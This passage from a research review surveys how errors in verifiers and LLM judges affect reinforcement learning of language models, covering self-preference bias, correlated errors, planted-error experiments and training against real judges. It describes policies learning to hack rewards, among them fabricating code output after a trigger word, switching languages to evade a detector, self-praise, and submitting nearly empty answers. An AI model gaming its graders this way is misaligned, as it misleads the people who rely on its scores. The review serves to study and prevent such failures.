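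Small models had the largest biases when measured this way. Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own answers 42 percentage points more often than the panel did, while Qwen2.5-14B chose its own only 2 points more often. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons, so it is an imperfect standard.

Chen and colleagues also had a separate LLM rewrite both models' answers in the same style while keeping their content. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, self-preference fell from 19 points to 7. Style therefore seems to cause part of the bias. This makes the bias a response-dependent error, which a policy might be able to exploit by learning the judge's style.

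Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that LLM judges can be biased for or against their own answers. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and two other LLMs scored the answers out of 10. Each model then compared its own answer with others scored within 0.25 points of it, seeing every pair in both orders. The paper measures bias as the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times, minus the share in which it chose an arbitrarily designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

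Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had almost no bias. The bias ranged from −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat.

Both parts of this measure have weaknesses. The rank correlation between the two LLMs that defined equal quality was only 0.66, so some "equal" pairs probably differ in quality. The baseline also corrects for less than Yang and colleagues intend. Either answer in a pair can be the designated one, so the baseline equals half the share of pairs that the judge decides the same way in both orders. It therefore corrects for inconsistency between orders but not for a preference for some style. A judge that favors lists and also writes lists appears to prefer its own answers. The difference between favoring a style and favoring its own answers matters little to a designer who trains a model on that judge's rewards.

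*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that all eight models in a medical study favoured their own answers. The models, which came from four developers, answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, and each then ranked all eight anonymous answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the grading criteria did not weaken the effect, and revealing which model had written each answer reduced it by only 0.09 places.

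The result again depends on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but gave them scores 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Training on this judge's rankings would therefore introduce the opposite bias from training on its scores.

Comparing judges on the same answer removes the effect of differences in answer quality, but it treats the other judges' opinion as the standard. Suppose a model treats a certain drug as safe in pregnancy, both when it writes an answer and when it judges one. It will then rank its own answer highly. If the other seven models disagree, this counts as self-preference even if the model is right. Ansari and colleagues have not completed their physician review, so their data cannot yet show how many of these preferences are mistakes.

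*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that models were poor at catching their own errors on medical image questions with known answers. The odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the model's own answer was wrong than when it was right. At that ratio, a model that rejected 5% of its correct answers would accept about 75% of its wrong ones, which gives J = 0.20. This imbalance rules out a single error rate for all responses but is compatible with class-conditional noise.

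### Errors within a training group

Errors can also correlate within the groups of responses that GRPO compares. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B to each of 24,998 mathematics prompts and graded them with rule-based checkers. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.530. By the formula for effective votes, with responses in place of judges, a group of eight contains as much information about the checker's error rate as

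8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530) = 1.70

independent responses. Responses to the same prompt often share a form of answer that the checker handles badly. In an earlier audit, Xin's *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), the checkers received correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms. Changes in spacing alone made one checker reject 50% of them and another only 4%. Within groups, too, the correlation depended strongly on the form of the answer:

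| Form of answer | Groups | Correlation | Effective responses out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with a unit in words | 2,444 | 0.00 | 8.0 |
| Extra space at the end | 1,723 | 0.09 | 4.8 |
| Small number | 8,648 | 0.38 | 2.2 |
| Fraction | 3,826 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Other symbolic expression | 7,550 | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Square root | 270 | 0.69 | 1.4 |

As Xin points out, the pooled correlation doesn't prove that errors are dependent once the prompt is fixed. Suppose a checker never errs on 90% of prompts, and errs on each response to the other 10% independently with probability 0.56. The correlation across all groups is also 0.53. This checker violates the assumption of one error rate for all prompts, but satisfies the assumptions of the version of the theory that gives each prompt its own rates. Xin also calculated the correlation without human judgements of correctness, so there is no independent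 check on which verdicts were errors.

In GRPO, as derived earlier, subtracting the group average leaves an average update proportional to J even if the errors within a group are correlated. But correlation makes individual updates less predictable and invalidates formulas that treat verdicts in a group as independent, such as the variance correction of El Mansouri and colleagues. Groups with eight identical verdicts, which produce no reward-based update, made up about 65% of Xin's sample, compared with the 9% expected if each response independently had a 26% chance of acceptance. Differences in difficulty between prompts could explain much of that gap even with a perfect checker.

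These figures come from rule-based checkers and may not apply to LLM judges. An LLM judge can handle unusual spacing, but it could still accept the same plausible mistake in all eight responses.

### Wrong answers from stronger models

A policy usually becomes more capable during training, so it matters whether a judge's error rates depend on the capability of the model it grades. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 15 models, each of which solved problems and verified the others' solutions. The test used 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in verbal reasoning, and the verifiers did not see the correct answers.

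Verifiers recognized correct solutions fairly reliably, whichever model had written them, but were much worse at rejecting wrong solutions from strong models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. If it accepted 95% of correct solutions in both cases, J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) would fall from 0.63 to 0.12.

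Zhou and colleagues compared the solvers on the same problems, those on which every solver had made at least one mistake. The false positive rate on a given prompt therefore still depends on which model wrote the wrong solution, so the independence assumption fails even if error rates can vary from prompt to prompt, as El Mansouri and colleagues allow. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak models often contradict themselves, which a verifier can spot, whereas strong models make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. When they had another LLM look for superficial errors, it found fewer in the solutions of stronger models.

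False negatives instead depended on the problem. Verifiers often solved a problem themselves and compared the results, and their own solutions were more likely to be wrong on hard problems. In the hard set, 39% of wrongful rejections contained such a mistake.

When solvers were strong, filtering their solutions with GPT-4o improved accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points, little more than filtering with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and weaker verifier. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer verifiers may catch errors they missed.

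Errors in the answer key could account for part of the trend. Suppose 2% of the reference answers are wrong. If a solver fails on half of all problems, about 2% of its solutions marked wrong are actually correct, but if it fails on only 3%, the share rises to about 40%. A verifier is right to accept those solutions. Restricting the comparison to problems that every solver sometimes gets wrong does not remove this effect, because a wrong reference answer makes correct solutions look like failures. Zhou and colleagues added an LLM to their automatic answer checker to reduce wrongful rejections, but this doesn't correct the key.

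### Rare errors and a changing policy

Comparing different models also does not directly show how one model's mistakes change during training. Qwen3-32B was not trained on Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts, so such training did not cause the mistakes that Qwen2.5-72B missed. A policy trained against a verifier could learn new mistakes that the verifier accepts, or stop making some of its old ones.

A fixed test set is especially unlikely to reveal errors that are rare at the start. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, persuasive wrong answers eventually took over even when they made up only 0.05% of the initial output. A random sample of 1,000 initial responses has a 61% chance of containing none, and the sample must grow to about 6,000 to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Even then, one wrong verdict among thousands would hardly change the estimated error rate or the correlation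 between judges.

A test set can also overstate the danger of judge errors. Kohli's judges agreed on 29 wrong labels in 1,000, but a policy can exploit such errors only if it can produce the responses that trigger them and training makes those responses more likely. A correlation coefficient measures neither condition, so researchers have to train a policy on the faulty rewards to test them.

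## Training experiments with planted errors

To measure what a policy learns from a judge's errors, researchers need to know the true reward. They can choose a task with a reliable automatic checker, such as arithmetic, and corrupt the checker's verdicts according to a rule they choose. They then train the policy on the corrupted verdicts and measure its true accuracy with the original checker.

### Random flips on programming problems

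To test their own theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the unit-test results at random. They used no KL penalty, stopped after 1,410 steps (two passes through the data) and ran each setting five times. The untrained model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
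| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicts the direction of the change in every row. In the two rows with J = 0.3, the gain was 1.8 times as large with only false negatives as with only false positives, which roughly fits the predicted 2.3-fold difference in speed.

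The last row fits less well. For a single prompt with these accuracies, the equation for wrong responses implies that the fall to 0.2% takes about 2,000 times as long as the rise to 16.0%, yet both happened within 1,410 steps. Rad and colleagues point to the length limit as a possible cause. Their software gives zero reward to any response that exceeds it, so if a deteriorating policy writes longer responses, the false negative rate rises and J falls further.

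These runs cannot show whether noise changes the accuracy the models would eventually reach. At J = 0.3, accuracy was still rising when training stopped, and the models had made at most 40% of the gain achieved with noise-free labels.

### Flipping whole questions or single responses

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped all the rewards for a question together. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped. Without noise it reached 75.9%. It learned nothing with half the questions flipped, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped.

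On a flipped question, the verifier accepts exactly the wrong answers, so J is −1 and the theory predicts that the policy will get worse on that question. Qwen's result suggests that learning from the correctly graded majority can outweigh this. The average J over all questions is 0.2 with 40% flipped and zero with 50%, which matches what happened. For Llama at 30%, the average is 0.4, and Gupta and Joshi note that this predicts slower learning, not collapse. But the average doesn't guarantee this when J is negative on 30% of the questions.

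Flipping single responses can do more damage than flipping whole groups. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner and colleagues found that flipping up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the noise-free run, while flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's normalization could explain the difference. Flipping a whole group reverses its advantages without changing their size, and a group of eight correct responses still produces no update. If each verdict flips separately with a probability of 10%, 57% of such groups contain at least one rejection. When only one response is rejected, it gets an advantage of −2.65, although it is as correct as the other seven.

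### Larger losses under a KL penalty

El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses from independent flips. They trained small models with Dr. GRPO and a KL penalty on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) or harder mathematics (MATH). The table gives the loss in percentage points at two noise levels.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without noise | Loss at J = 0.7 | Loss at J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
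| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3% | 4.9 | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7% | 5.9 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9% | 9.2 | 14.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2% | 12.8 | 27.4 |

Across all settings, the loss ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points and was largest for Llama-3.2-1B at J = 0.1. The error rates do not determine the loss, even when the errors are independent. But El Mansouri and colleagues used only one random seed, and Llama-3.2-3B did slightly better with more noise, so chance probably explains some of the differences.

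El Mansouri and colleagues' reward correction, given the true error rates, raised accuracy in all 16 of these Dr. GRPO settings, by 0.5 to 15.5 points. In one setting, Llama-3.2-1B with the correction finished five points above its noise-free run. Restoring the noise-free average cannot by itself explain that gap. The researchers suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, but the result comes from one seed and could be luck.

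### Why the results on random flips differ

The KL penalty is one reason El Mansouri and colleagues saw larger losses than Lv and colleagues. With this penalty, as derived earlier, random noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles. El Mansouri and colleagues also removed clipping, which limits how far a single update can change a response's probability. In a 50-step check with Llama-3.2-1B, restoring the usual clipping raised accuracy under noise by 6 to 7 points. The check included no noise-free run, so clipping might have helped just as much without noise.

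Results also depend on the model and the test. Gupta and Joshi discuss *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Random rewards have J = 0, so the theory predicts no systematic gain. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on a newer test.

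Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think clipping amplifies reasoning habits the model already has. Others suspect that the model saw the test during pretraining, because it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. Either way, a high MATH-500 score after noisy training is weak evidence that a Qwen model learned from the labels. But Qwen2.5-7B failed to learn when the labels for half the questions were flipped, which suggests that the labels mattered in that experiment.

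### Errors that depend on the response

Egashira and colleagues planted errors that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid. They had models add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so that they could check every answer exactly and generate new problems at each step. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, sampling four answers per problem. They set the difficulty so that about 20% of answers were correct at first and about 90% after training with a perfect checker.

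They sort the training runs into four outcomes:

- **Ideal:** the checker makes practically no errors.
- **Delay:** true accuracy rises more slowly but reaches a similar level.
- **Plateau:** true accuracy rises but settles at a lower level.
- **Collapse:** true accuracy eventually falls, usually to a very low level.

The next table gives the trained models' accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
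|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common formula style | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
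| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

OLMo3-7B scored 80.0% with the planted errors, 13.5 points below its error-free result, so "delay" understates the harm. The untrained Qwen model solved 20.6% of the problems at the sampling temperature used in training but 53.3% at a lower, less random one. Much of its rise to a plateau of 64% or 69% could therefore come from more consistent sampling instead of better arithmetic.

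Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the policies learned to avoid them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, so almost no correct answers earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Accuracy then rose for both models, though later than usual. A policy cannot avoid these errors if the checker rejects every answer to a category of questions.

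Systematic false positives were much more harmful. When the checker accepted approximate answers, the false positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then received the same reward, so the advantages were close to zero and learning stalled.

When the trigger word was "Certainly", the policy began its answer with it and still worked through the sum, mostly correctly. When the trigger word was "python", the policy wrote code and then made up the output. In one example it gave about −33.05 for a sum whose true value is 79.637.

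### How a low initial error rate can end in collapse

The false positive rate for a trigger word is at first the share of wrong answers that contain the word, which can be very low. GRPO can still reinforce such an answer strongly. If 20% of answers are correct and the four answers in a group are independent, 41% of groups contain no correct answer. With a perfect checker, these groups produce no update. If the checker accepts one of the four wrong answers because it contains "python", that answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58, so the false positive alone determines the group's update.

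No one could have predicted the collapse from J. This checker accepts every correct answer, so its false negative rate is zero and J can never be negative. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, accuracy can then stall but not fall. The collapse may be explained by the leakage that Moya and colleagues describe, in which hacks become more common relative to correct answers even though the verifier always accepts both.

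Removing errors can make the outcome worse. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted approximate answers and narrowed its range to one side of the true value. With a true value of 100 and a 10% tolerance, the original checker accepts 90 to 110, and the new one accepts only 100 to 110. The new checker makes fewer errors on the starting policy's answers, but the policies trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided range pushes the policy towards systematic over- or underestimation.

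The effect also depended on how reliably the trigger earned a reward. When "python" earned one only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover at around step 100. The replicator model would predict this recovery, since correct answers always earn a reward and therefore outgrow answers that earn one only 80% of the time. When the word earned a reward 50% of the time, neither policy exploited it.

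### Conditional advantage

To explain why "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues introduce the conditional advantage of a pattern *t*:

C(t) = average of A\*_i over the responses i that contain t,

where A\*_i is the advantage that a perfect checker would give response i. It is positive if responses with the pattern are better than average and negative if they are worse. Suppose one response in a group of four is correct. Its advantage is +1.73, and the other three get −0.58. A pattern that appears in the correct response and one wrong response has a conditional advantage of +0.58. A pattern that appears in two wrong responses has −0.58.

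They then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a certain three-word phrase. They chose phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four examples show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
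| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers and led to a plateau, even when they were rare at first. For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the outcome depended on their initial frequency. "Let me verify" disappeared during training and did no harm. "Reason step by" came to dominate the outputs, and the policy eventually repeated the prompt instead of answering.

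Every answer containing the phrase earned the full reward, so direct reinforcement should have made even "let me verify" more common. Reinforcing correct answers without the phrase must have lowered its probability by more than direct reinforcement raised it, which amounts to negative leakage.

Conditional advantage is hard to use as a warning because computing it requires true labels for the policy's responses and a guess at which pattern the judge rewards.

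### The same error with a different policy

Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the policy. Egashira and colleagues repeated some runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect. But accepting approximate answers, which caused only a plateau in the base models, led to collapse at every tolerance they tried except the smallest, 0.01%. They think this happened because the model could already produce nearly correct answers.

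Errors can also interact. When the checker both rejected English and accepted "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped using the word, and its training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely under the same checker.

Egashira and colleagues also used the perfect checker for only some of the steps. Using it at one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The main outcomes held across three random seeds and for a 32-billion-parameter model, but all these experiments used a single arithmetic task.

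### Answer keys made from the model's own mistakes

The trigger words are a planted version of policy-driven errors. Zhu and Kang came closest to planting shared errors, by training a model against an answer key that contained the model's own mistakes. They started from a dataset by Shao and colleagues that was supposed to contain wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but 8 of the 20 answers they sampled were correct. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and removed the problems whose recorded answer matched one, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

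They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mixtures of correct and wrong answer keys. As the share of wrong keys rose, the model's average test score fell steadily further below the score from clean data, from 1.5 points lower at 10% to 9.8 points lower at 100%. With only wrong keys, the model scored about 9 points lower on MATH-500 and AMC problems, and 10 to 11 points lower on the harder AIME. Two of the competition sets appeared after the model's release, so it could not have memorized them.

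The model earned 2.5 times as much reward from the wrong keys as from correct ones, because it was already inclined to make those mistakes. It also wrote shorter, less varied answers. On AIME, its answers averaged 932 tokens with only wrong keys, compared with 1,343 with clean data. With a single attempt per problem, it still did better than before training, but no better than a model that Zhu and Kang had rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. With several attempts, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model, so training had reduced the range of problems it could solve.

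A wrong answer key misleads the policy less than flipping every reward for that question. Suppose 30% of the policy's wrong answers match the wrong key. The verifier then rejects all correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, so J is −0.3, compared with −1 for flipped rewards. J averages 0.35 when half the keys are wrong and the rest are perfect, but zero when half the questions have flipped rewards. This could explain why Lv and colleagues' model learned nothing with rewards flipped on half the questions, while Zhu and Kang's model still learned with half the keys wrong.

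When Zhu and Kang used random keys, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, although by the reasoning above random keys should have been harmless, since the policy would hardly ever match them. GRPO's normalization may again explain the drop. In their groups of 16, a single accidental match has an advantage of +3.87, and groups without a match produce no update, so the entire training signal comes from accidental matches.

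Zhu and Kang tested five modifications of GRPO with half the answer keys wrong, including the forward correction with the true noise rate. None improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every test, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data.

Like the wrong keys, an LLM judge that has learned the same false fact as the policy would accept the false answer and reject the true one. But a judge might accept both, which would be less harmful. The wrong keys also stay fixed during training, so the policy cannot discover new errors by changing its style, as it might with a judge.

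Zhu and Kang found similar losses from natural annotation errors. They examined 600 questions from a public dataset for translating English into database queries and corrected 372 of them (62%). Five large models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original labels than when trained on the corrected ones. The forward correction again brought no consistent gain, and with one model it did much worse than ordinary GRPO.

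### Planted biases in an LLM judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted errors in a setting closer to everyday use of LLM judges. The judge scores open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of written criteria. A second judge looks only for one chosen feature, and the policy's reward is

rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not).

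Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a reward bonus for one of four features: certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a specific format. They tested each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical advice. They considered exploitation to have started at the step when the bonus had clearly raised the reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

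They also measured how strongly each feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. They used an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer contains the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does.

| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
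| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Specific format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| VerInstruct | Blessing phrases | Not given | Never |
| HealthBench | Specific format | Not given | Never |

Features that accompanied good answers tended to spread earlier, which agrees with the results on conditional advantage. However, a low odds ratio did not prevent exploitation. The policy still learned to exploit the bonus for self-praise in both datasets, but hundreds of steps later, so a shorter run would have made that bias look harmless. Wang and colleagues think the policy never exploited two of the biases because those features were too rare in their datasets, and that it might have done so with longer training.

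Once exploitation began, its speed seemed to depend on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the chosen words every time but the required format only 66% of the time. The format bias spread much more slowly than the others, taking about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

The self-praise bias did the most damage. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the model's score fell from 31.7 to 23.7 after training with the bonus and rose to 33.3 after training without it. On HealthBench, it fell from 42.8 to 36.1 with the bonus and rose to 47.4 without it. Arena-Hard, in which an LLM compares answers in pairs, didn't reveal the problem. The VerInstruct model trained to praise itself scored 10.5 there, higher than the 8.5 of the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues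 suspect that the evaluator also favors the learned habits.

Only the planted part of the error is known in these experiments. The rubric score used in place of the true reward comes from an LLM, Qwen3.5-27B, which may have its own biases.

### Does the kind of error matter more than its rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that an error's structure matters more than its rate. In their account, random errors mostly slow learning, false positives that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors that it cannot exploit reduce accuracy gradually or do limited damage. They cite Li and colleagues (2026) to extend the point to learning from comparisons. In that study, label errors depended on features of the behaviour being compared. In some settings, these errors severely degraded a leading noise-robust method, and a method with no noise handling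 often did better. One plausible reason is that a model can learn such errors as a regular pattern and then treat correct labels as outliers.

The experiments of Egashira and colleagues support the claim most directly because they changed the kind of error while keeping the task and models the same. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score by 3.4 points, while a trigger word that was rare at first lowered it by 85. The rate still matters among errors of the same kind. Doubling the share of wrong keys lowers the score further, and a trigger that works half the time is much less harmful than one that always works. Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that random errors can lower final accuracy under a KL penalty or a fixed training budget.

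Gupta and Joshi's evidence is narrower than one would expect from the number of studies. They take the distinction between random and systematic errors from a single study of arithmetic by Egashira and colleagues. Of the 46 studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, few of the policies exceed 32 billion parameters, and several central results rest on one random seed or one pairing of policy and judge. Because the studies have such different set-ups, Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of the effects, not their size. The reliance on Qwen is a particular concern because random rewards improved a Qwen model that may have been trained on the test questions. In addition, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions were flipped, while a Qwen model kept learning at 40%.

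## Training runs against real LLM judges

Researchers don't know an ordinary LLM judge's errors in advance, as they do when they plant an error, so they have to find them during the run. They usually save the policy at intervals and have both the training judge and a reference judge score its responses. The reference judge is a stronger or independent grader that plays no part in training. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the reference judge's score falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge.

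### Who grades whom

Published training runs differ in how closely the judge is related to the policy. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with feedback from an AI model guided by a fixed list of principles. OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) used reasoning models as judges in safety training. DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) comes closest to self-grading, because it bases rewards on the model's own verification results. Research experiments also often use a judge and policy from the same model family, such as one Qwen model trained on another's verdicts.

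Cost is the main reason for training against a weaker judge. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used its reference judge only for periodic checks because that judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

### Matching answers to a key

A judge's task is easiest when it can compare the response with a known answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied this case in mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They first tested rule-based checkers on fixed responses. Over 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average because they missed equivalent forms. The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. A checker's false negative rate can therefore change as the policy improves, even if the checker doesn't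 use a language model.

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards from both the rules and a small LLM, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which rechecked every answer the rules rejected. The policy's average score on six mathematics tests peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% after training with the rules alone and 41.0% before training.

The researchers then fine-tuned the judge. On fixed responses, it recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But it was a worse source of rewards than before fine-tuning. The policy's score peaked at 55.6%. After about 450 steps, the judge's rewards rose and diverged from those given by GPT-4o, the reference judge, and GPT-4o's rewards later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit nearly empty or meaningless answers.

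Static tests would not have predicted which judge the policy would exploit. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of misleading answer on each judge. The original accepted 24% of the nearly empty ones and the fine-tuned version accepted 30%, yet only the fine-tuned version failed in training. The researchers suspect their policy was too weak to exploit the original, in which case a stronger one might succeed. A third judge, trained to give its verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted 0.2% of these answers. Its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

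Whether a run exploits its judge also depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Li, Wu and Liu in which five of ten runs against the same kind of judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. One run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

### Grading against a rubric

Open-ended tasks such as medical advice have no answer key. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. An LLM judge decided whether the response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

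The study compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained policy's responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed with it on 92% in both fields.

Even the weak judge was accurate enough by the standards of the theory for random errors. Wrong acceptances made up 10.3% of all its medical verdicts, and wrong rejections made up 6.8%. If the panel considered 30% of the criteria met, the false positive rate would be 10.3/70, or 15%, and the false negative rate would be 6.8/30, or 23%. J would then be about 0.63, and random errors at those rates would slow learning without reversing it.

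Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart to find out what training had taught the policy. They took the criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, and calculated the weighted share of these that all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Wrong share of new credits, medical | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
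| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter policies, the share under the weak medical judge again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The share of wrong credits can rise even if their number doesn't. If 64 wrong credits accompany 100 genuine improvements, the share is 39%. If genuine improvements between checkpoints later fall to 34 and wrong credits stay at 64, the share is 65%. But scores on HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, provide separate evidence of harm. The policy trained on the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained on the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

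Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort, by cause, 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly credited a response with meeting a criterion. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response only implied or left out, and in 29% it credited something merely related to the criterion. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same. Long answers that touch on many topics would probably trigger these errors without any strange text, and responses became four times as long under the weak medical judge.

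Yang, Guo and colleagues found a similar decline with a different policy and reference judge. They trained Qwen3-8B on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, and every 20 steps they had GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade it on questions outside the training set. On the hard part of HealthBench, the score Claude gave peaked at 31% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. The gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the score Claude gave fell 22 points from its peak.

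### The scaling law for overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) described this rise and fall mathematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model as the true reward, fitted smaller reward models to its labels, and trained policies on the smaller ones. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. The gain in true reward from reinforcement learning approximately followed

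gain = d · (α − β · log d),

where α and β are constants estimated from the runs. The gain peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at log d = α/β. If α/β = 3, for example, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 55 nats, and the whole gain is gone at about 400.

The law describes how far a policy can move before the true reward declines, but not which responses the reward model overrates, so constants measured for one judge and policy may not apply to another pair.

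### A better judge with an incomplete rubric

A rubric can reward the wrong thing even when a judge applies it perfectly. In the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained and untrained policies' responses. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when judging without it. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

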